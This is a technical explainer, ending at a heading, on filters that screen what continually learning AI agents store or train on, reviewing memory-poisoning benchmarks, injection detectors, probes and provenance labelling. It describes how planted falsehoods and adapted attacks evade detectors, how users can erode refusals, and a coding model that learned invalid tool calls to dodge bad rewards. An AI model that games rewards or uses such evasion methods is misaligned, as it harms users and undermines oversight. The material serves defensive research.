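# Filters on what a deployed AI agent is allowed to learn from

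## How a deployed agent learns, and where a filter can stand

A deployed agent is a language model in real use that can call tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and take many steps to finish a task. Such agents used to start every job exactly as their developers had released them. Now some agents write notes and read them the next day, and at least one company retrains its model every few hours on its users' logged work. Researchers use the term continual learning for lasting changes in what an agent knows or does that result from experience after release.

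An agent that learns from its work can learn the wrong thing. An admission filter checks material from the agent's experience and admits, rejects, edits or holds it back before it can change the agent. How much the filter can do depends on how the agent learns. Designers have not settled on one method, so a filter that works well today may have no material to check in a few years.

### One working day, three channels

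Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to upgrade a project to the new version of a library. The agent searches the web and reads a stranger's upgrade guide. When it starts to edit a file by hand, the developer stops it and explains that a script generates that file, so the agent should change the template instead. The agent does so, the tests pass, and the task ends. What the agent retains from the task depends on the learning channel, the route by which experience changes the agent.

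One channel is external memory, meaning text or records stored outside the model and read back in later sessions. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists four kinds of notes that the agent writes for itself: the user's role and preferences, corrections and confirmed approaches, ongoing work and decisions, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. The remark about the template would count as a correction. Claude Code would not write a note about the code changes, because it skips whatever it can work out again from the codebase. The stranger's guide might result in a pointer or no note. The notes are plain text files on the developer's machine. At the start of each conversation, the agent loads the top of an index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and opens the longer notes when it needs them.

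Fine-tuning, the further training of a released model on chosen examples, would keep something quite different from the same day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that training changes, to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The cycle takes about five hours. The hand edit would probably earn a poor reward and the finished task a good one. Together with many other people's sessions, both would slightly change a model that serves other customers too, without anyone writing down "change the template".

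Test-time training changes the weights during use, on the current input or material related to it. In the basic method, as *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes it, the model keeps training to predict the next token of the text in front of it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, applied this to agents in the middle of their tasks. Every five steps, their system trains on a piece of the agent's recent history, which can be the agent's reasoning and action, what the environment returned, or a summary of progress. In the developer's session, the stranger's guide could therefore affect the weights a few steps after the agent opened it. Wang and colleagues train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and reset it between tasks, so nothing from the guide would remain in the weights by evening. Other designs keep the changes for later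 sessions. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), the data from each session that a human and an agent finish together go into the version of the agent that the human meets next.

### The update as a formula

The three channels fit one expression, which comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 120 professional tasks that tests whether agents improve with experience. Without its time index it reads:

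(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the state stored outside them (notes, skills, saved records), and e for the experience available to learn from, including any ratings or feedback. U is the procedure that turns these into new weights θ′ and a new stored state s′. External memory changes only s. Fine-tuning changes θ. Test-time training also changes θ, if the adapter counts as part of the weights, but it does so sooner and often only temporarily. *Continual Learning Exam* treats test-time training as part of continual learning when later sessions keep the useful changes. In the benchmark's trials, all 17 combinations of model and surrounding software ran with θ frozen, so anything those agents carried from one task to the next was stored in s.

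The same e can pass through more than one channel. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model that learned from its own attempts at 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. Some versions replayed past attempts as text in the model's context, some trained an adapter on them, and some did both. Replayed text alone raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning (training on rewards) to the best text-only version brought it to 51.6%. A designer guided by these results will want both channels, and a filter on only one would still let e through the other.

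Material in s can also move into the weights later. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes a "sleep" phase in which a model moves knowledge from its short-term context into its weights. Under a scheme like that, s becomes a source of training material. A note that passed a filter for notes, where the worst outcome was one bad file that somebody could delete, might become a training example that nobody screened as one.

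### Where bad lessons come from

The stranger's guide is the most obvious risk. An agent on the open web reads text by people whom neither its user nor its developer knows, and some of them may have planted that text so that the agent learns something its owner does not want. This is called poisoning. An outsider can do it without an account with the agent's developer, just by putting text where the agent will read it.

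Users can teach bad lessons more directly, since the agent is supposed to learn from them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies its users. When it refuses a request, some users push back by saying they are security professionals, and often they are. Over thousands of exchanges, the assistant learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate people, and it refuses less. A user deliberately trying to weaken the refusals would leave much the same traces in the log as an annoyed developer with a deadline, so a filter would have trouble telling them apart.

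A third source is the agent's own mistakes, which can occur without anyone else's involvement. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent gets stuck and repeats itself, training on its recent text makes it repeat itself more, and the next update then trains on that repetition. In their runs, failed tasks showed an early and sustained rise in repeated training text, while successful tasks kept adding new material. They do not claim that repetition alone causes the failure.

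An agent can also generalise badly from experience that nobody has tampered with, and become worse even while doing its job well. The fullest treatment is *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a six-post forum series from 2026 by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. It argues that a developer can choose the tasks a model trains on before release and drop the ones that encourage bad habits, but nobody chooses deployment tasks with that in mind. The series compares agents to people at work, where someone paid by the billable hour can become less honest about hours and someone in sales may get better at manipulation.

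This part of their case relies more on analogy than on measurements of deployed agents, though Mirtaheri and colleagues report a mild instance. When their agents had past attempts in context, they looked things up less, as one would hope, but they also often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. Adding reinforcement learning helped restore these checks.

### Why tests before release do not cover this

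Developers and government institutes test a model before release on the assumption that users will get the model they tested. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that continual learning breaks this assumption, because evaluators report on one model and users then work with its successors. In the essay's example, an assistant picks up knowledge of exploits from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, so the original finding about its dangerous capabilities goes out of date without anyone having misused the assistant. Continuous testing is an imperfect remedy, because the model also learns from the tests and may learn to pass them. In *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chan says that many research techniques for evaluating and aligning models also assume a single static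 base model.

The Oxford essay applies its argument only to weights. It sets memory aside on the grounds that stored documents don't change the model and that an operator can delete them. An operator can indeed delete them, but an agent's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. The jump from 28.8% to 49.4% in the experiments of Mirtaheri and colleagues happened with no change to the weights, and a test of that model with an empty context would have missed both its new skill and its new habit of skipping checks.

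Subramani and colleagues include memory in their version of the problem. Safety measures used to have what they call a last-mover advantage, because they were applied after the model had finished learning. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post of the series, they consider filling a test agent's memory with invented records to imitate months of use. They doubt that this would reproduce how events in a real history cause one another, and they expect repeated audits of live agents to be expensive. They are cautiously optimistic that ordinary audits will be enough for learning that stays in text and within bounds.

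### What an admission filter does

A filter acts earlier than any audit, on the material itself. It is a function of three things:

F(x, p, H) → admit, reject, edit or quarantine

The item is x, and its provenance p is the record of who supplied it and how it reached the agent. H is the history of what the filter admitted before. The update U then runs on what F admits instead of on all of e.

Real filters often use only one of these inputs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, strips secrets out of the memories it generates, which requires only x. The feature's documentation page, *Memories*, also describes an optional setting that keeps a whole conversation out of memory if the agent used web search or certain other external tools in it. That rule is blunt because it depends on p alone. In the running example, it would exclude the developer's correction along with the stranger's guide, because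 both occurred in one conversation. Wang and colleagues use H by comparing the text proposed for training with the text of earlier updates. A filter without H cannot defend against someone who teaches an agent a lesson gradually, in pieces that each look innocuous.

Editing an item means admitting it in altered form, for example with a password redacted. Wang and colleagues prefer a different edit, which keeps a repetitive update but gives its repeated stretches less weight in training. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) calls for filtering or anonymising the records of an agent's work before an agent like the one it describes learns from real users, because their personal details might otherwise persist in the agent's knowledge file.

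Quarantine holds an item until a reviewer approves it or more evidence supports it. Codex already waits until a conversation has been idle for a while before summarising it. This is close to the delay quarantine needs, although its purpose is to avoid summarising unfinished work. For learning that updates a model's weights, Subramani and colleagues suggest algorithms that withhold an update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on.

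Rejecting training examples can itself teach an agent bad behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a bad reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

### Three things to judge

A filter can act at three points between an agent's experience and the resulting change in the agent. It can check the raw input, such as a web page or a session log. It can check the candidate, which is the exact text the agent proposes to store or the training example a pipeline has made from the log. Or it can check the effect by comparing the agent's behavior with and without the lesson. This last kind of filter is called an effect test.

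| Channel | Raw input | Candidate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | Pages, messages and tool results from the session | The note, word for word | Behaviour with the note in context and without it |
| Fine-tuning | Logged sessions and users' responses | Training examples with their ratings or rewards | The new weights, before release |
| Test-time training | The current context | The text chosen for the next update, often the raw input unchanged | The changed weights, in the middle of a task |

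All three exist in every channel, but how practical and useful each one is varies. Fine-tuning leaves the most time for an effect test because the new weights don't have to be deployed immediately. Cursor, for example, runs each new version of Composer against its test suites and deploys it only if the results are good. In test-time training, the agent needs the changed weights for its next steps, so an effect test would have to finish between steps. Checking the candidate may also add little there. When a method trains directly on what the agent has just read, the candidate is the same text as the raw input. A method that trains on a summary gives the filter a second text to examine.

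External memory is the only place where the candidate, such as the note about the template, is itself the change to s. Subramani and colleagues point out that if an agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can check what the agent retained as well as what it was shown. A filter or the developer can read the note and find that the agent has drawn too broad a rule from one remark, such as that it must never edit any file by hand. With fine-tuning, a filter can read the full training example, but only an effect test gives evidence of what the model learned from it.

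This is a strong reason to prefer text where text is adequate, but it applies only while people can read the memory. Subramani and colleagues expect that some agents will share memories in forms that people cannot read, and for those a check on the candidate would lose most of its value. Even when a note is readable, its effect may be hard to predict. In the experiments of Mirtaheri and colleagues, the agents that skipped their checks had readable records of their own past attempts. A reviewer could have approved every one of those records as a true account of the work without any warning that the agents would skip checks.

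## Classifiers that read the content

The simplest admission filter looks only at x, the item itself, and ignores who supplied it and what the agent learned before. Usually it is a content classifier, a program that takes in text and puts out a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. The filter compares that score with a threshold:

F(x) = reject if s(x) > τ, otherwise admit

Here s is the classifier and τ is the threshold. If the stranger's upgrade guide scores 0.7, an agent with a threshold of 0.5 will not learn from it, but an agent with a threshold of 0.8 will. Lowering τ raises both the detection rate (the share of bad items the filter catches) and the false alarm rate (the share of good items it stops).

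Developers have to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed detections. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of the training data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than half as much as a miss. An admission filter may need different weights, because an agent can keep a bad lesson after the conversation ends.

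### Rules, detectors, judges and probes

Most of today's classifiers are built to detect prompt injection, which is text containing commands meant to hijack an AI model. The commands can be direct (typed to the model) or indirect (hidden in a web page or tool result that the model reads while working). *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) ran several classifiers on the same collections of direct and indirect injections. It also ran them on harmless text, both ordinary instructions and NotInject, a set of sentences that contain words typical of attacks.

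| Classifier | Direct commands caught | Indirect commands caught | False alarms, NotInject | False alarms, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern rules | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (small detector) | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 (small detector) | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |

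Pattern rules search for fixed wording, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions. They run in microseconds and anyone can read them, but an attacker can evade them by rewording. Their scores can also be misleading. Karunanidhi's own rule-based system caught 62% of the indirect commands, far more than the simple rules in the table, but every catch came from a component that searches for leaked passwords and keys. It caught them because the test attacks happened to contain strings shaped like passwords and keys.

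A small trained detector is a language model, often with around a hundred million parameters, fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. It can recognise rewordings that no rule lists. It can also learn a shortcut. *InjecGuard* (2024) shows that such detectors label text as malicious just because it contains trigger words like "ignore", which explains the 42.8% in the table. A coding agent with this filter might refuse to learn from a changelog that tells developers to ignore a warning.

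Using a large model as a judge requires no training. The developer writes a prompt that asks a general-purpose model whether a text is safe, and the filter acts on the answer. Judges did best in Karunanidhi's comparison, even though both were small models by current standards. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, found that a check of this type blocked only 9 of 2,250 harmless turns. However, a judge adds delay, about a second per item in one test. It also follows instructions, so it may follow those in the text it is judging.

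*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) avoids this last problem by using a 279-million-parameter model that can label words but cannot carry out commands. The model marks and deletes every word addressed to an AI, whether or not it is harmful, on the principle that data should not contain instructions. The rest of the text goes through, whereas other filters would reject all of it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a larger fine-tuned model that also takes the user's instruction into account.

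Probes do not work on the words directly. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In its simplest form it averages a weighted sum over the n tokens of the text:

s(x) = (1/n) Σ w · a_j

where a_j is the activation at token j and w is the set of weights that training has found. If the agent's own model has to read the text anyway, the activations already exist and the probe costs almost nothing. Kramár and colleagues' best probes came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

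A designer can also combine the two in a cascade. The probe scores everything, the filter settles the clear cases, and only cases that score between two thresholds go to a judge. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error by sending 8% of cases to Flash than by using either classifier alone, though their error bars are wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports the same advantage for a different task. An admission filter could reasonably quarantine the cases that score between the thresholds. The work at Google DeepMind has already informed probes that run in Gemini, but these look for misuse, not poisoned lessons.

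### MPBench

Text that contains no command can still harm an agent that learns. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a benchmark that covers this case. It has 3,240 test cases with planted text and 2,997 harmless ones for measuring false alarms. In each planted case, an agent gets an everyday task, such as handling an email or a file, and the material for that task includes the planted text. When the session ends, a judge model checks whether the lesson in that text has reached the agent's memory. The agent is then asked a related question in a new session, to test whether the lesson changes what it does.

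Dash and colleagues divide the planted texts by what a classifier could notice. Strong-signal texts order the agent to remember something, or repeat a claim so often that a summary of the session is likely to keep it. Weak-signal texts give a false fact in a neutral tone, or describe a past success that never happened. If the stranger's upgrade guide were poisoned, a line ordering AI assistants to remember a download address would be a strong signal, while a passing mention that the new version gets its settings from that address would be a weak one.

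Dash and colleagues ran four detectors on these texts: CommandSans, DataFilter, PIGuard and PromptArmor. PIGuard is the later name of InjecGuard, a small detector whose developers tried to train it not to flag text just for containing trigger words. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts an ordinary large model to find injected commands and remove them. Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted every detector except DataFilter for memory poisoning and measured again.

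| Detector and size | Version | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Detection, strong signal | Detection, weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, 86 million | Original | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| PIGuard | Retrained | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| DataFilter, 8 billion | Original | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans, 279 million | Original | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
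| CommandSans | Retrained | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PromptArmor, 70 billion | Original | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PromptArmor | Adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

PromptArmor was the best of the four but still missed about a third of the planted texts. CommandSans and DataFilter stopped around half of the harmless cases. CommandSans probably did so because it is designed to catch instructions to an AI, and some of the harmless cases contain a legitimate request to remember something.

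### Why plausible falsehoods get through

Shi and colleagues had measured PromptArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain commands meant to divert an agent from its task. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the contaminated texts and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. Part of the difference from MPBench may come from the model, because Dash and colleagues ran PromptArmor on Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. But the 84% and 43% results came from the same model, so the gap between them must come from the texts.

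PromptArmor's judge can look for two signs of injected text, which tends to resemble an instruction and to depart from what the user asked for. A plausible false fact shows neither sign. For example, a false line about logging in, placed in a network manual, reads like the rest of the manual and is on the topic the user asked about.

Retraining can teach a detector a new pattern only if the planted texts share one that harmless texts lack. The results suggest that such patterns exist but are of limited use. PIGuard improved by 28 points on weak signals, nearly closing the gap with strong ones, but it got slightly worse on strong signals and its false alarm rate rose sixteenfold. PromptArmor did not improve on weak signals at all. The clearest gain was the drop in CommandSans's false alarm rate from 45% to under 9%. After retraining or adaptation, three detectors of very different sizes all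 caught between 42% and 47% of the weak-signal texts.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, so no amount of training data would remove it. The similar scores support this conclusion, but the largest detector was an old model that had also written the variable parts of the test cases. A stronger judge with wider knowledge might recognise that a well-known library has never fetched its settings from the address in the guide, but it could not know whether a particular company's network does.

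Karunanidhi planted 360 false statements in an agent's memory, such as a wrong count of the user's playlists, and put each one through a four-stage filter of rules and a judge. The filter, which had caught 83% of indirect commands, stopped none of them. The share of questions that the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%, although the false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory. He argues that to recognise a wrong count, a filter would already need the right one, and then nobody would need the memory. This is convincing for private facts but less so for public ones, which a filter could look up, though it would then no longer be relying on the text alone.

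His detection rate of zero is compatible with the 43% on MPBench. Many of MPBench's falsehoods must serve an attacker's purpose, such as stealing a password, so a judge may detect an odd address or advice to skip a security check. A wrong number of playlists contains no such clue.

Other published figures vary just as widely. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports a judge that made no mistakes on three older attacks, tested on 20 poisoned and 50 harmless entries for each. At least one of those attacks relies on optimised trigger phrases, which look odd. In *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), four safety classifiers let the text through in 90% to 100% of the checks on 70 planted entries. AprielGuard, which its developers had trained on memory poisoning, let every one through. A detection rate for "memory poisoning" means little without a description of the planted text.

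### Two agents, one model

MPBench also compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, without any added detector. OpenClaw stored the planted lesson in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Both ran on the same open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference must come from the software around it. Dash and colleagues attribute it to the write policy, the standing instructions about what to store. Hermes's policy encourages the model to save more. Hermes also condenses its memory when it reaches only 2,200 characters, and planted text can enter the record in the process.

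The policy mattered most where the detectors were weakest. When the planted text was set to trigger a write only after the user said something like "yes", the agents were fairly close, at 68% for OpenClaw and 76% for Hermes. With neutral false facts, OpenClaw stored 8% and Hermes 65%. OpenClaw's more restrictive policy on writes thus kept out a larger share of false facts than any of the four detectors caught among weak-signal texts. It may also have kept out useful facts, which MPBench does not count.

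Hermes was also more likely to act on what it had stored. A planted lesson affected the later session in 65% of cases with Hermes and 17% with OpenClaw. Hermes puts its memory into the model's context at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw's model must search for a record before using it.

These percentages come from one model in a partly simulated setting. Unlike real web pages, the planted text in the email, chat and web tasks arrived in a block labelled as external data, which the agent had instructions not to trust.

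### Hardened prompts, a scanner and probes

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and got better results from classifiers, though on text that gives a classifier more to detect. Its 700 test cases pair documents with false memories about the user. Each document contains a hidden instruction meant to make an assistant store the false memory. With no defence, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs when it controlled its own memory tool.

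One defence was to harden the assistant's prompt, which makes the agent's own model do the classifying. A short warning about instructions in documents cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of stored falsehoods from 89% to zero but hardly affected GPT-5.5, whose rate was still 95%. Pulipaka and colleagues then used an optimisation program to rewrite the warning, based on examples of where it had failed. The new version cut the rate to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model.

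That protection weakened for some models when the researchers adapted the planted text to the defence. Kimi-K2.6 stored 65% of the false memories and GPT-5.5 stored 15%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still stored none. Combining the simple warning with markers around the document worked better for Kimi-K2.6, which stored 3%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still stored more than half. A developer who changes the model behind an agent would have to test the hardened prompt again.

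The optimised warning has a drawback that the tests did not measure. It tells the model to save something only when the user's own typed message explicitly asks for it. In 840 trials with the two kinds of warning, assistants obeyed nearly every direct request to remember something. But under a strict reading of that rule, a coding agent would not save the developer's remark about the template, because the developer corrected the agent without asking it to save anything. The trials also contained no documents, so they don't show whether a hardened assistant can still learn something true from a document.

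The scanner is a separate model that reads a document before the assistant does. It flags a document that contains planted instructions and quotes their beginning and end, so that a program can cut them out and keep the rest. The best scanner, the open-weight model Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and no clean ones. It located the planted passage in at least about 96% of cases. Much smaller Gemma models flagged between 68% and 88% of the poisoned documents and located far fewer of the planted passages. As in PromptArmor's tests on AgentDojo, the planted passages were commands rather than plain false statements.

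The researchers also trained probes on the activations of six open-weight models. They used only 125 documents, each in a clean version and in versions with planted text at the end or at a random position. The best probe for each model reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.95 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

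AUROC describes a classifier's scores before anyone sets a threshold, so it isn't a detection rate. Suppose that 5% of clean documents score higher than every poisoned one, and the rest score lower. The AUROC is 0.95, but a filter using this classifier must block at least 5% of clean documents to catch any poisoned ones. For an agent that reads thousands of pages a day, the blocked clean pages could far outnumber the attacks.

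One of the six models, GPT-OSS-20B, did not store any planted memory in a related test on the same documents, but the probe on its activations was among the best. A probe can thus detect planted text even when the model does not act on it. This is useful in a filter, but a high probe score does not predict that the model would learn the lesson. Pulipaka and colleagues did not try their adapted attack on the scanner or the probes. Since adaptation undid much of the best prompt's benefit for Kimi-K2.6, the high scores of the other two defences are best read as results against an attacker who does not know about them.

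### The same classifier before any channel

s(x) does not depend on what happens to x afterwards, so a developer can use the same classifier on a note before the agent stores it, on a logged session before fine-tuning, or, if the classifier is fast enough, on a passage before test-time training. If agents stopped writing notes and learned only through their weights, a classifier that looks for commands to an AI could still check the text they train on.

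Moving a classifier to a new kind of text takes some care, because texts differ in length. A note may be one sentence, while a session log may cover a whole day's work. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts close to a million tokens long. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks, because a few bad lines hardly change the average of a huge text. Scoring short stretches and taking the highest score reduced the misses to 3%. A filter that works on notes could fail on logs for the same reason.

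Probes can also become less accurate when a model's weights change, because each probe is trained on the activations of a particular model. Pulipaka and colleagues moved probes from one model to another. With a simple method of matching the activations, the probes did no better than chance, but a more careful alignment recovered most of their performance. An updated version of the same model should differ much less than a different model does, but if an agent keeps changing its weights, its probe could gradually become less accurate. One solution is to run the probe on a separate model that never learns, though both models then have to read everything.

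Whichever classifier is used, it has only the text to go on. Some training data makes a model worse without containing any visible fault, and a true statement and a false one can differ by a single digit. The right decision can also depend on where the text came from. "This file is generated, so change the template" is a valuable correction when the developer types it, but it may be a trap when it appears in a stranger's guide. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to give both the same score.

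## Checks on where the material came from

A filter can tell the developer's remark from the stranger's copy of it if it also receives p, the record of how each sentence reached the agent. An attacker can reword a web page, and a model that summarises the page rewords it again, but the text still came from that page. A provenance check relies only on where the text came from, so it can stop the plausible falsehoods that classifiers miss. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, measured 1.3 microseconds per decision for such a check, compared with about two seconds for a model acting as judge.

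The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that each memory write carry a full provenance record: the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence and the history of changes. Most filters use only a label with a few possible values.

### Labels on arrival

The software around the model assigns the label when material arrives, based on the channel it came through, regardless of its content. Louck's design distinguishes four origins: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself, and untrusted outside sources. A tool counts as trusted only if the operator has put it on a list and the software can verify its identity, for example from signed responses. The stranger's upgrade guide came through the browser, so it starts as untrusted, however official it sounds.

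A source label is useful only if a rule sets what the agent may learn from material with that label. Under Louck's rule, only records from the user or a trusted tool may justify a consequential action, such as a payment or a changed setting. Untrusted records can't, and neither can the agent's own notes, though the notes may inform its answers.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the kinds of claim a source can establish, which a single scale of trust does not. A calendar tool can establish that a time slot is free, but not that the user wants to book it. By the same reasoning, the coding agent could learn from a test runner that a test fails on Windows, but not that the developer has stopped caring about Windows.

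### One summary from three sources

Suppose the coding agent summarizes part of its day's work in one note. The note draws on a claim from the guide, a remark from the developer, and output from a package manager that the agent ran before it opened the guide.

| Material | Channel | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The new version gets its settings from a certain address | Web page | Untrusted |
| A script generates this file, so change the template | Typed by the developer | Trusted |
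| The project has version 4 installed | Package manager | Trusted |
| One note that combines all of this | Written by the model | Untrusted |

The last row follows from a rule that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, take from older work on computer security. Information-flow control means attaching labels to data, carrying them along as a program uses the data, and checking them before anything important happens. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, the rule for combining labels, called the join and written ⊔, is:

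T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

The note's label is therefore U ⊔ T ⊔ T = U. More generous rules don't work. If the note took the highest label among its parts, the stranger's address would gain the developer's authority. A majority vote would have the same result here, because the two trusted inputs would outvote the untrusted one while its claim stayed in the note.

Tool calls follow the same rule. Louck's software can't track what happens inside a tool, so it gives the output the lowest trust level of anything that went in. Otherwise, an attacker's text could pass through a trusted translation tool and come out marked as trusted. If the agent runs the project's tests after following the guide, the results are untrusted too, because the tests ran on code that the guide had influenced.

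The developer's correction is true and useful, but the combined note is an untrusted record, so a filter that refuses such records discards the correction along with the stranger's address. The software could avoid this by asking the model for separate notes and showing it only the developer's messages when it writes the trusted one. That takes more model calls, and no trusted note could then connect the developer's correction with anything on the web.

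### When nearly everything is untrusted

If an agent browses all day, almost every step it takes soon depends partly on untrusted material. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label and tracking the labels becomes pointless.

Karunanidhi measured how much this can reduce accuracy. His memory system ranks records by their similarity to the question plus a bonus for trusted sources. With his product's default bonus, the ranking gave no significant protection against his planted falsehoods. A larger bonus raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5%, but only by preventing the agent from retrieving nearly all untrusted records. He then removed the attack and labeled the records that held the right answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the agent did not retrieve a record with the answer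 for any of the 120 questions.

One way to soften the rule, which *APPA* (2026) describes from earlier work, is to pass on labels only from inputs that probably influenced the output. This would save the developer's correction if the analysis found that the guide had not influenced it, but a wrong estimate would let a planted claim through as trusted.

Another way is to let the system give material a higher label later. In Louck's system, an untrusted value can justify an action if two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user approves that exact action. When he removed this route, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. In *PerMIT* (2026), untrusted text can become trusted only if the software shows it to the user and the user confirms it. The software then copies exactly those words into a new trusted record. Costa and colleagues warn that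 people tire of such requests. A developer who has never seen the address in the guide may also approve it because it looks reasonable.

### Why the model cannot assign the labels

Models are bad at telling where each part of their context came from, so asking them would be simpler but unreliable. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, even when the tags around it mark another source. Dash and colleagues list the same weakness among the causes of memory poisoning.

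Zhan and colleagues tested whether models preserve the limits of a claim's source when they write memories. They used pairs of histories containing the same claim. In one history the user stated it, and in the other it came only from a source that could not speak for the user, such as a third-party report. They tested seven ways of writing memory on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some of the unauthorised claims were stored with more authority than their source allowed. The remaining combination avoided the error only by storing none of these claims.

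Instructions reduced the problem but did not solve it. When the researchers made sure that the models kept the claim, 56% of the unauthorised cases gained authority. Telling the models to preserve the speaker and any endorsement as well reduced this to 10%. A label stored beside the memory worked best. A model chose the message that best supported each memory, and ordinary software turned that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. This method keeps more useful material than the join does, but it depends on the model choosing the right message.

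Material needs a source label before it is summarized. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that filtering by source afterwards fails, because a careless summary has already removed the source. In one of its tests, attacks succeeded only 8.3% of the time, but in 99% of cases outside content was rewritten into a form with higher authority, so a developer who watched only for bad actions would have thought the memory fairly safe.

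Software can also get the labels wrong. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, coding agents have a model summarise the older part, a step called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. A mixture of the user's words, web pages and tool results therefore received the highest label among its parts, when the join would have given it the lowest.

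They then tested two programs that decide from the user's request which actions to permit. In one test, the user had already said whom to pay, and a planted notice gave a different account number as plain data. The programs permitted payment to the planted account in 91% and 59% of cases when they worked from a strong model's summary, and in none when they worked from the user's own words.

Fei and colleagues also proved that better summaries cannot fix this. Let a be the share of genuine records that a filter accepts and b the share of forged ones. For any filter that sees only text,

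a − b ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. With d = 0.1, a filter that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. The proof concerns permission to act, but the same argument covers a filter that decides what to store. It explains why classifiers catch planted commands, which have few innocent twins, much better than planted facts, which have many.

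The proposed remedy is to authenticate each user message on arrival and keep it word for word when the agent's history is compacted into a summary. The agent still reads the summary, but the program that grants permissions receives only the user's messages, complete and in order. If a check fails, the program permits nothing. In 40 test runs under attack, none of the attacker's actions succeeded.

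### CaMeL and FIDES

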